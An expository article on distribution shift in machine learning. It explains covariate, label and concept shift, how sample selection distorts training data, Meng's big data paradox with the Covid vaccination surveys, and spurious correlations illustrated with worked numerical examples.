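# How training data come to differ from deployment data, and how the difference is measured

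## Training, test and deployment distributions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a machine-learning model and the data it is applied to in use. More exactly, it is a difference between the joint distributions of the two, which give the probability of every combination of an input and its correct answer. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of a company that wrote recognition software for its own cameras and decides to sell it to owners of other cameras. Storkey asks whether the company needs to worry. It often does, and its own tests may not reveal the problem.

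### Risk and the assumption of independent draws

In supervised learning, a developer collects n records, each with an input X (such as the pixels of an image or the words of an e-mail) and a label Y (the right answer, such as "cat" or "spam"). A learning algorithm then searches for a function f that predicts labels from inputs. To compare candidate functions, the developer chooses a loss L(f(x), y), which measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest loss for classification is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

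The risk of f under a distribution P is its average loss there:

R(f, P) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The sum runs over every possible pair of input and label. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of a mistake. P is unknown, so the algorithm cannot compute this sum. It instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n available records.

The assumption that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) connects the two quantities. "Identically distributed" means that every record comes from the same P. "Independent" means that one record carries no information about the next beyond what P already implies. If both hold, the empirical risk of any fixed f approaches R(f, P) as n grows (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). Standard methods also assume that future cases come from P. Without that assumption,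 a low risk under P does not guarantee a low risk on those cases.

The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution behind the cases met in use, so users experience R(f, Q). *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) illustrates the gap between training and deployment with a shop that must decide how much stock to order. If each unsold item costs h and each missed sale costs b, the best order is the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. In an invented example with b = 3 and h = 1, the shop should order enough to cover demand on 75% of days. If past demand was spread evenly between 0 and 100 items a day, that means 75 items. If demand then shifts to between 20 and 120, the best order is 95, and a shop that still orders 75 runs out on 45% of days instead of 25%. More sales records from the old period would not correct the order, because they would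 only help the shop estimate the old quantile more precisely.

### From the population to the data set

Suppose a postal service wants a model that reads handwritten characters on envelopes. Its target population, meaning all the cases the model should work on, is every character that anyone will write on an envelope, including those written in a hurry.

Suppose a project team collects handwritten characters from envelopes at one sorting office in one month, which excludes most of the population. The team then removes the illegible characters. Storkey points out that people write some characters unclearly more often than others, so this cleaning can change the proportions of the characters as well as their neatness. A selection variable S equals 1 if a case enters the data set and 0 if it does not. The data set follows the distribution of the cases with S = 1, which may differ from the distribution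 of the population.

The next step is measurement, in which a scanner turns ink into a grid of pixels. Storkey models this step as a map g from an unobserved underlying input x₀ to the recorded input, x = g(x₀). The map depends on the lens, the lighting and the software, so it may be different for the sorting machines in service than for the scanner that produced the training data.

An annotator then looks at the scan and types what it seems to show. A hastily written 7 can look like a 1, and if the annotator misreads it, the data set will contain a 1 where the writer meant a 7.

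The team splits the records only at this point, shuffling them and putting perhaps 80% into a training set and the other 20% into a test set. The test set exposes overfitting, where a flexible model fits its training examples tightly but fails on new ones. An overfitted model's error on its training examples is a "sometimes wildly" optimistic estimate of its error on new data, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021).

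But the shuffle comes after every record has passed through the same sorting office, cleaning, scanner and annotators. The training and test sets are therefore both drawn from P, so the average loss on the test set estimates R(f, P), not R(f, Q). The test set also lacks the scrawls that the team threw away, and its images have the same lighting as the training images. Its labels repeat the mistake of marking uncrossed 7s as 1s, so a model that has learned this mistake scores higher than one that reads those digits correctly.

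Suppose that a fifth of the characters in real use are scrawls of the kind the team discarded, and that the model correctly reads 98% of neat characters and 60% of scrawls. Its accuracy is then 98% on the test set, which contains only neat characters, but about 90% in use (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60). Enlarging the test set from a thousand characters to a million would shrink the margin of error from about 0.9 points to 0.03, but the estimate would stay near 98% as long as scrawls were left out.

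A random split can also break the "independent" half of the assumption. If one person addressed fifty of the envelopes, the shuffle puts some of them in both the training and test sets, and the model can score higher by recognising handwriting it has already seen. Keeping each writer's records on one side of the split removes this advantage, but only if the writers' identities were recorded. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such splitting schemes, warns that they can miss hidden families, duplicate sources and links through a shared device. It also concludes that no validation within a data set can repair an unrepresentative sample or systematic label error.

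The size of the resulting optimism depends on the task. For language tasks, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, made the test deliberately harder, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the most biased splits they could construct often underestimated the error on newly collected samples from the same domain. They recommended using several independently collected test sets or, failing that, multiple biased splits. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) also lists random splits as a source of optimistic estimates, but it cites Søgaard and colleagues for the point, so it isn't independent confirmation.

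A second, independently collected data set helps, but the biomarkers paper notes that two teams can recruit the same unrepresentative kind of participant. Storkey writes that in most realistic settings a practitioner "would be negligent" not to check a model in its actual environment before rolling it out. He makes an exception for one-off predictions such as election forecasts, where the true answers arrive too late to be of use. Otherwise, he argues, even a few labelled cases from deployment reveal a lot about a shift.

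### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of an input and a label together can be taken apart in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the chance of label y given input x, and P(x | y) is the chance of input x among cases with label y. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift the inputs change and the chance of each label given the input does not ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input):

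Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk of somebody who smokes exactly as before (Storkey sets aside passive smoking and other complications). A model that has P(y | x) right for every x therefore still gives the right probabilities, although its average error may change if the new population has more hard cases. The change in inputs is a serious problem when the model is only an approximation. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can be tolerably accurate over the old range of inputs and far off over the new one. It is also a serious problem when the new inputs look nothing like the training set. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier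 trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons.

In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, the labels occur in new proportions while the inputs within each label stay the same:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y)

A spam filter might be trained on mail that is half spam, then used on an inbox where only one message in ten is spam. Spam and good mail each look the same in both places. If the filter correctly gives a message an 80% chance of being spam in the training data, the odds are 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the inbox are 4 to 1 multiplied by the new ratio of spam to good mail, 1 to 9. That gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, so a filter that blocks such messages in the inbox will be wrong more often than right.

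Concept shift is a change in the chance of a label given the same input:

Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)

Concept shift can arise when a class has meaning only relative to a frame of reference, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) observes. For example, a salary that counted as high income thirty years ago may be ordinary today, but a model trained on the old records will still classify it as high.

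Read literally, the broad definition of concept shift also covers most cases of label shift. In the spam example, the probability of the label given the message changed too. The *Adjusted Count* paper avoids this overlap by also requiring that the distribution of inputs stay the same, Q(x) = P(x). Label shift normally violates this requirement, since an inbox with less spam has a different mix of messages.

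Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, distinguish covariate shift from label shift by whether the inputs x cause the label y or the label causes the inputs. In their account, a card user's behaviour determines the fraud label, so it is natural to hold P(y | x) fixed, and the relevant shift is covariate shift. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so P(x | y) is stable and a change in how common the disease is gives label shift. The distinction is helpful when the causal direction is clear, but less so for something like a photograph with a caption, where one could argue for either direction.

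### What changed and why it changed

These three names describe what changed between P and Q but not why, and the same cause can produce any of the three changes.

Selection can cause covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. Consider a lender that trains a default model on its own past loans and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it approved people strictly on recorded income, its data contain too few low earners, but the chance of default at each income is the same as in the population. This is covariate shift. If it lent to everybody but later balanced the data by keeping every default and one in ten of the repaid loans, the labels have the wrong proportions, which is label shift. If its officers screened applicants on income and also on interview impressions that no one recorded, the approved applicants at a given income may be safer than all applicants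 at that income. The chance of default given the record then differs between P and Q, which is concept shift.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. They treat biased selection and changing environments as causes that can lead to different types of shift, not as types themselves. For instance, a change of season or region can alter the inputs, the label proportions or the relation between inputs and labels.

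Some papers do not separate the type of shift from its cause. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls the covariate-shift formula "individual selection bias" and includes changes in image style and evolving clinical conditions under that name. It also lists label shift as a cause, alongside selection bias and spurious correlation (a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere). This naming could lead a reader who finds that Q(x) differs from P(x) to believe that somebody selected the data badly, even if the inputs changed only because the cameras were now recording at night.

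### Where the terms come from

The term "covariate shift" dates from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira was thinking of sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. He showed that, with enough data, the best correction for a model of the wrong form is to weight each record by the density ratio, which is the input's probability in the population divided by its probability in the sample. If the model has the right form, using no weights is best. In the 2009 volume, he recalled coining the term for the paper's title. He added that covariate shift is a special form of a wider subject that statisticians had long known as selection bias or incomplete data.

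That volume grew out of a 2006 workshop, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit it with the first use of "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions. Storkey's chapter lists six forms: covariate shift, prior probability shift, sample selection bias, deliberately rebalanced data, changes in measurement, and changes in the mix of sources. The list includes both descriptions of what changed and reasons for the change. It does not include concept shift, a name that Moreno-Torres and colleagues adapted from "concept drift", an older term in work on data that change over time.

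They wrote their paper to end the confusion over names, but it defines prior probability shift inconsistently. The formal definition holds P(x | y) fixed, while the closing summary holds P(y | x) fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift in the second way. The difference matters because if P(y | x) is fixed, the proportions of the labels can change only when the inputs change, so the second definition describes a case of covariate shift.

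Papers also use different terms for the arrival of a new class. Tamang and colleagues call it "concept" or "semantic" shift when a classifier of cats and dogs encounters a fox, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a new class as an example of label shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps to the usual formulas but treats "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms. When two papers appear to disagree about, say, whether label shift is easy to correct, they may be defining it differently, so it helps to compare their formulas before their results.

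## How choosing which cases to include changes the distribution

Almost every data set leaves out most of its target population. This is harmless if the cases are chosen purely at random, because the included cases then differ from the omitted ones only by random variation. If some kinds of case are more likely to be included than others, the distribution shifts, and the type of shift depends on what affects a case's chance of being included.

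### The selection formula

Suppose a model has to work on the whole target population, so that the deployment distribution Q is the distribution of that population. Now consider the probability that a case drawn at random from the population has input x and label y and also enters the data set, so that the selection variable S equals 1. It equals the probability of drawing such a case times its chance of getting in, Q(x, y) · Pr(S = 1 | x, y). It also equals the share of all cases that get in times the share of the data set that such cases make up, Pr(S = 1) · P(x, y). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by Pr(S = 1) gives the training distribution:

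P(x, y) = Pr(x, y | S = 1) = Pr(S = 1 | x, y) · Q(x, y) / Pr(S = 1)

A type of case that is twice as likely as average to be included is therefore twice as common in the data as in the population. Only the relative chances of inclusion affect P. If every case becomes twice as likely to be included, Pr(S = 1) doubles too, and P stays the same.

Storkey's chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues mentions the example of measuring car speeds from a fixed point beside a motorway. Suppose half the cars on the road travel at 60 km/h and half at 120. The fast cars pass the point twice as often, so they supply two-thirds of the readings. Even with a perfectly accurate speed gun, the average reading is 100 km/h, although the average speed of the cars on the road is 90.

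Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguished four cases, according to what the chance of selection depends on:

| Selection depends on | What stays the same | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | The whole distribution | None |
| The input x only | The chance of each label given the input | Covariate shift |
| The label y only | The distribution of inputs within each label | Label shift |
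| Both x and y | In general, neither | Usually concept shift |

Statisticians who study missing data call data "missing completely at random" if selection depends on nothing, "missing at random" if it depends only on the inputs, and "not missing at random" if it depends on both the inputs and the labels. Despite the name, data that are "missing at random" can still be a very skewed sample.

### Selection on the inputs

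If selection depends only on the input x, cases with the same input are equally likely to be included whatever their label, so only the mix of inputs changes.

Zadrozny considers this the most important case for people who build classifiers, but it holds only if the recorded input includes everything that affected selection. For example, a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment can learn only from patients whose doctors chose to treat them. Its inputs must therefore include whatever the doctors considered when making that choice, even factors that don't directly affect the side effects. A doctor's unrecorded impressions could cause concept shift, just as the loan officers' did.

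Even when the condition holds, selection bias affects some learning methods more than others. Zadrozny calls a method "local" if, with enough data, its result depends only on P(y | x), and "global" if it also depends on P(x). She took the Adult data set, a standard set of census records, and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. She then tested each method on people of all ages. With logistic regression, the gap in performance between biased and random training sets shrank as the sets grew. With naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each label, the error rate rose as she added biased examples. A support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary, improved with more data, but the gap never disappeared. Decision trees did well, which surprised Zadrozny because her analysis had classed them as global.

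The good result for logistic regression depends on Zadrozny's assumption that the model can represent the true P(y | x). In her simulation it could, because she generated the labels from a logistic function. When a model cannot represent the true P(y | x), the mix of inputs affects the fit, which is why Shimodaira proposed weights for such models.

However, selection can bias the evaluation whatever learning method is used, because a test score is an average over inputs and so depends on how common each input is in the test set. Zadrozny therefore argues that accounting for selection is more important when evaluating a model than when training it.

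Her method gives each test record a weight of Pr(S = 1) / Pr(S = 1 | x), which equals the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). She demonstrated it on records of charity donors, whose average donation was 15.62. She selected people in the lower income bands with probability 0.3 and those in the higher bands with probability 0.9, for an overall rate of 0.6. Since richer people gave more, the plain average of the selected records was consistently too high over 1,000 repetitions. With weights of 2 for the lower bands (0.6/0.3) and two-thirds for the higher bands (0.6/0.9), the estimates centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more than the plain averages.

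Zadrozny knew the selection probabilities in this example because she had set them. In practice an analyst has to estimate them, but that requires only the inputs of the selected and unselected cases, not their labels. For example, a hospital may know a treatment's outcome only for the patients who received it, but it has the other patients' records too.

The term "sample selection bias" is confusing because it has two meanings. Zadrozny uses it for selection on the inputs, while Storkey uses it for selection that depends on the label and treats selection on the inputs as simple covariate shift. Storkey also wrongly describes Zadrozny's paper as being about selection on the label.

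### Inputs that can never enter the data

Zadrozny's weights also require every input to have some chance of selection. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) includes the same requirement in its formal model of selection. If Pr(S = 1 | x) is zero for some input x, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero, and the training data contain no record to weight, so their support is narrower than the population's.

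A lender that approves nobody with an income below 20,000 has no records of whether such people would repay. A model trained on the lender's records will still produce a default probability for an applicant who earns 15,000, by extending whatever pattern it found among higher earners. The estimate may be good, but the lender's test set can't confirm it, because it also contains nobody with an income below 20,000.

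Astronomers face this problem when they classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011) describes training sets that miss significant regions of the space of possible stars. One of its remedies is to select the stars in the new data whose labels would help the model most and have people study them by hand. Reweighting the old records can't replace these labels, because there are no records from the missing regions to reweight. Without the labels, astronomers have to assume that the old pattern continues into those regions.

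Weighting causes problems well before the chance of selection reaches zero. If a type of case is a thousand times less likely than average to be included, each record of that type has a weight of 1,000, so one labelling mistake counts as much as a thousand ordinary records. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) restates Zadrozny's theorem but also cites a finding that the errors from weighting can become excessively large when selection is strong.

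### Selection on the label

Developers often select cases by label deliberately. If one class is very rare, collecting enough examples of it may require an enormous data set. Storkey explains that developers commonly discard most of the larger class, since they already have plenty of examples and the extra ones add computation.

Take a population of 10,000 patients, of whom 10% have an illness. A hospital builds a data set from all 1,000 ill patients and one in nine of the 9,000 healthy ones, which gives 1,000 of each. It trains a classifier with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the healthy). Because the patients within each class are a fair sample of that class, both figures carry over to the full population. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table applies them to every patient in the data set and in the population:

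| | Balanced data set | Full population |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are ill) | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A flag is right 90% of the time in the data set but only 50% of the time in use. The classifier still tells ill patients from healthy ones as well as before, but there are nine times as many healthy patients for each ill one, and so nine times as many false alarms. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would miss this change, because accuracy is 90% in both columns. The two accuracies match only because of the numbers chosen for this example. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would have 90% accuracy on the balanced data but 86% on the population.

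The correction follows from the selection formula. An ill patient was nine times as likely as a healthy one to enter the data set, so for any given input, the odds of illness in the data are nine times the odds in the population:

odds in the population = odds in the data × Pr(S = 1 | healthy) / Pr(S = 1 | ill) = odds in the data / 9

If the classifier gives a patient a 90% chance of being ill, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by nine gives odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. By the same calculation, a 50% chance becomes 10%. This is the same adjustment as for the spam filter, except that the factor comes from the selection rates, which the hospital knows because it set them. The adjustment restores the odds for the original population, so it would be wrong in a specialist clinic where half of the patients are ill.

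Storkey notes that practitioners often skip the correction, sometimes out of naivety and sometimes because the uncorrected classifier seems to perform better. He points out that skipping it amounts to deciding how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. If the hospital flags every patient the uncorrected classifier scores above 50%, it flags every patient whose true chance of being ill is above 10%. This is the best policy if missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital may well agree with that ratio, but it arose from making the classes equal, without anyone judging how harmful a missed diagnosis is.

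### Selection on both

Selection that depends on both the input and the label can create a relationship between them that does not exist in the population. Suppose half of all new restaurants have a good location, half have good food, and the two are independent. A restaurant survives its first year only if it has at least one of them. Out of 100 new restaurants, 25 have both, 25 have only the location, 25 have only the food, and 25 have neither. The last group closes, and a guidebook reviews the other 75.

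Half of the guidebook's restaurants with a good location have good food, just as in the population, but all of those with a bad location do, since they would have closed otherwise. In the guidebook, each trait has a probability of 2/3, and the probability of having both is 1/3 instead of the 4/9 that independence would imply. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. Each trait has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5. Statisticians call this effect of selection Berkson's paradox.

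A model trained on the guidebook would learn that a bad location guarantees good food. That rule would be right every time on a test set drawn from the guidebook, but only half the time on newly opened restaurants. This is concept shift, because P(y | x) differs between the guidebook and the new restaurants. A larger sample would not remove the correlation. A guidebook to 75,000 restaurants would contain it too, and the model would estimate it more precisely.

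Zadrozny writes that, with this kind of selection, nobody can hope to learn the true mapping from inputs to labels using only the selected cases. Learning it also requires information about what controls selection, for both the excluded and the included cases.

Economists normally assume they face this harder problem. For example, they observe wages only for people who have jobs. Someone who could earn very little may decide not to work, so at any level of education, the wages in the data tend to be higher than what people with that education could earn on average. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the problem as a missing variable in the regression and applied the idea to women's labour supply. The first stage of the method estimates each person's probability of being in the sample, using data on people both in and outside it. The second stage adds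 a term calculated from that probability to the ordinary regression.

Heckman derived the estimator for normally distributed errors, and Zadrozny notes that it applies only to linear regression. The correction therefore relies on an assumption about the people whose wages nobody observed, and the observed wages can't be used to check it.

### Why more data do not help

A natural response to a skewed sample is to collect a larger one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for how much that achieves when the goal is to estimate a population average, such as the share of voters who support a candidate:

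sample average − population average = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between the outcome and the selection variable S. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

The formula follows from writing the sample average as the population average of the product of S and the outcome, divided by f, the population average of S. Subtracting the population average of the outcome leaves the covariance between S and the outcome, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and S, which is always 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives the middle term. The derivation doesn't depend on a statistical model, but it does assume that the recorded answers are true.

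Suppose that a population is evenly split on some question, so that σ is 0.5. If the sample covers 1% of the population and ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which comes to 2.5 points when n is about 400. In general, the equivalent random sample has a size of roughly

f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

This expression includes the share of the population that the records cover, but not the number of records. So 10,000 records from a population of a million are worth about 400 random ones, and so are 2.3 million records from the 230 million eligible voters in the United States. The second example comes from Meng, who estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey of the 2016 election.

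Even a correlation of 0.005 can produce an error of 2.5 points. In an evenly split population, this correlation arises if 1.05% of one side and 0.95% of the other respond. The respondents then divide 52.5% to 47.5%.

Now suppose the pollster collects ten times as many responses in the same way, so that 10.5% of one side respond and 9.5% of the other. The respondents still divide 52.5% to 47.5%, because the selection formula depends only on the two sides' relative chances of responding. The larger f would have reduced the error if ρ had stayed at 0.005, but ρ has risen to about 0.017 and cancelled the gain. To reduce the error, the pollster has to make the two sides' response rates more equal or reach nearly everyone.

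Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely small. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in 2016, Meng puts its typical value under random sampling at about 0.00008. He doubts that any process in which people choose whether to respond could keep ρ that small.

More data does make the estimate look more certain. If an estimate is 2.5 points off, the usual margin of error is about one point on either side with 10,000 responses and 0.3 points with 100,000. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The sample alone can't reveal the problem, because everyone in it has S = 1. Calculating a correlation with S requires the true answer from another source, such as an election.

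Meng's paper is about population averages and leaves predictions for individuals to a sequel. But a model's score on a test set is also an average, so the identity applies to it, with the model's loss on each case as the outcome. This is why a larger test set of neat characters would not have corrected the postal service's estimate. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of data that accumulate passively in social systems, similarly argues that adding data is a very inefficient way to fix sampling problems.

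### The vaccine surveys

The Covid-19 vaccination campaign provided an unusually good test of these ideas because health authorities counted the people who had received a vaccine. *Are We There Yet?* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official figures. The Delphi–Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 in each round, and the Axios–Ipsos poll about 1,000.

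The two largest surveys of vaccine uptake were the least accurate. The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that by the end of May 2021, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 70%, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's figure was 53%. Household Pulse's estimate was 14 points too high. If Delphi–Facebook's respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 0.2 points. Its actual error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people.

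*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to *Are We There Yet?*, questions what the data defect correlation can show about a survey, though it does not dispute that the estimates were off. The correlation leaves out every source of error except sampling, so if some respondents falsely said they had been vaccinated, the calculation would count this as selection. The reply also argues that the correlation doesn't indicate whether a survey is suitable for other purposes, such as following trends. This is reasonable, since a survey that is always ten points too high will still measure a five-point rise correctly.

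The bias in these surveys may not have been that steady. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Seven of the eight surveys that began by June 2021 underestimated uptake, while most of the later ones overestimated it. Because these were different surveys, the change does not prove that the bias of any one of them drifted. But combining them to follow the trend would have made uptake appear to rise faster than it did.

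A similar result to the American one appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and one with 2,700 against the government's vaccination records from May to September 2021. The larger survey's error averaged 37%, and the smaller one's averaged 14%. In both countries the smaller survey had a more careful design, so the comparison shows that size did not make up for how people came to be in the sample, not that size itself does harm.

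### Balancing, filtering and pruning

The selection formula applies whether cases are left out on purpose or by accident. A developer who deletes records changes the distribution in the same way as people who ignore a survey, but the developer can know the rule that determined which cases were left out.

The hospital balanced its data set using a known rule that depends only on the label. Quality filters can be more troublesome. Suppose a team suspects that some of its labels are wrong, and deletes every record whose label disagrees with an existing model's prediction. Suppose also that for a certain kind of input, 80% of cases truly belong to class A and 20% to class B, and the model predicts A. The filter removes the mistakes, but it also removes every genuine B, so A appears certain. This rule depends on the input and the label together, and it has produced concept shift. If the team filters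 before splitting the records into training and test sets, a model that always answers A for such inputs will score 100% on them in testing and 80% in use.

Data pruning means discarding part of a training set to reduce computation while trying to preserve performance on the original distribution. Liu and colleagues call it a "dual problem" of individual selection bias, their term for covariate shift. Researchers correcting selection bias have to accept the data they were given and adjust the training to suit the target distribution, whereas researchers who prune choose the data so that a model trained on the remainder works on the original distribution. In both cases a model learns from one distribution and has to perform on another, and Liu and colleagues suggest that methods developed for either problem could help with the other.

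Their formal definition covers only pruning rules based on the input alone, so the parallel with covariate shift holds. A rule that ranks records by how badly a model predicts their labels also uses the label, so it can change P(y | x), as the quality filter did.

This need not be a problem if the developer records the selection probabilities. Local case-control sampling, a method for training logistic regression on a small part of a large data set, is more likely to keep records whose actual class was given a low probability by an existing model. Suppose that model correctly gives class A an 80% chance for the same kind of input as before. The method keeps each A with probability 0.2 and each B with probability 0.8. Out of 100 records, it keeps 16 of the 80 As and 16 of the 20 Bs, so the classes look equally likely. Multiplying the odds of A by 0.8/0.2 restores the true odds of 4 to 1.

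The quality filter allows no such correction, even if the team recorded exactly how the filter worked, because the filter had zero probability of keeping a B. When selection was not deliberate, the probabilities have to come from knowledge of how the data arose. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that methods for correcting selection generally depend on this kind of information about what caused it.

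## How small and unbalanced samples create misleading correlations

The correlation in the restaurant guidebook came entirely from selection. Misleading correlations also arise without bad selection, when there are too few records overall or too few of one kind. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on these "spurious correlations". The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. The survey first came out as *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, with Wenqian Ye as first author, so some papers cite it as "Ye et al." It took its present title in a 2025 revision.

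The survey defines a spurious correlation as an association, across training records, between the label y and a spurious attribute a that is "non-predictive" of the label. For example, the cows in a set of photographs may usually stand on grass. Grass does predict the label "cow" in those photographs, so "non-predictive" makes sense only for some other set of cases, such as photographs of cows in a desert. The definition does not specify which set.

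According to the survey, spurious correlations often come from selection biases. When several rules fit limited data equally well, a learning algorithm may select the simplest, even if that rule relies on a spurious attribute. Unbalanced groups can lead a model to rely on correlations that don't hold for the smaller groups. Sampling noise, the random variation in any sample, can look like a real pattern. The revised survey relates the preference for simple rules to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn easy patterns first and sometimes ignore harder ones that predict better.

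This one-paragraph account does not model how cases are selected or measure the resulting shift. It also uses the term "selection bias" too broadly. A small random sample of the deployment cases involves no biased selection and no distribution shift, since P equals Q. A model trained on it can still learn misleading correlations, but more data will fix this.

### Chance correlations

Take n records and p features that have nothing to do with the label. In the sample, the correlation between any one of these features and the label is rarely exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the probability that it exceeds some value t in either direction is at most about 2e^(−nt²/2). The expected number of features that exceed t is at most p times that. Setting this number to 1 gives a rough size for the largest chance correlation:

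t = √(2 ln(2p)/n)

With 100 records and 1,000 irrelevant features, t is 0.39, which slightly overestimates the largest correlation. The actual value will usually be nearer 0.34. If the label and the feature each split the records in half, a correlation of 0.34 means that the feature appears in about 67% of one class and 33% of the other. A model that relied on this feature would be right on 67% of its training records and 50% of new ones.

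With 10,000 records, t falls to 0.04. The number of features affects t much less than the number of records does, because t depends only on the logarithm of the number of features. With 100 records, going from a thousand irrelevant features to a million raises t only from 0.39 to 0.54.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this kind of error with a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears in a new sample. An ordinary random test set can also expose the error, because its records played no part in creating the pattern. It can't do this reliably if the developer searches all 100 records for the best feature before splitting them, because the test records will have influenced the choice and will seem to confirm it.

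Adding records does not shrink a correlation that comes from biased selection, such as the guidebook's −0.5. By contrast, chance alone would typically produce a correlation between location and food of about 0.12 in a guidebook to 75 restaurants and 0.004 in one to 75,000. A correlation much stronger than chance would typically produce at that sample size is therefore unlikely to be noise, but its size doesn't show whether it comes from selection or from a real relationship in the population.

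### Unbalanced groups

A large data set can still contain very few cases of a particular kind. Waterbirds, a set of images that researchers built to study this problem, asks a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each bird appears against a background of land or water, which gives four groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, list 4,795 training images, with 3,498 in the largest group and 56 in the smallest. The full breakdown is:

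| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The correlation between bird and background is 0.87. With 4,795 records, the largest of 1,000 correlations arising by chance would be about 0.06, so this one is not noise.

A model that classified images using only the background would correctly label 4,555 of them, or 95%. It would get every image in the two mismatched groups wrong. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on each background in deployment, the model's accuracy would be 50%.

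Even a model that uses the bird's appearance can gain from also using the background. Suppose a bird's shape and plumage are 30 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. The training set has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so the odds from appearance alone are about 9 to 1 for a waterbird. But a land background is about 19 times as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds. If appearance and background are independent within each class, a land background cuts the odds to about 1 to 2, and the model classifies the bird as a landbird. This calculation is correct for the training distribution. Where backgrounds carry no information, the correct probability of a waterbird would be 90%, but the model gives 32%.

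If every photograph shows the bird clearly enough to determine its label, a new mix of birds and backgrounds is covariate shift, because the distribution of images changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same. For a model given only the background, the same change is concept shift, because the probability of a landbird given a land background has changed.

Jiang and colleagues give two losses that help to expose this problem. If R_g is a model's average loss within group g, and P(g) is that group's share of the data, then:

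average loss = Σ P(g) · R_g

worst-group loss = the largest R_g

Standard training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. A model could mislabel every waterbird on land and still reach 98.8% accuracy on data with the group proportions in the table.

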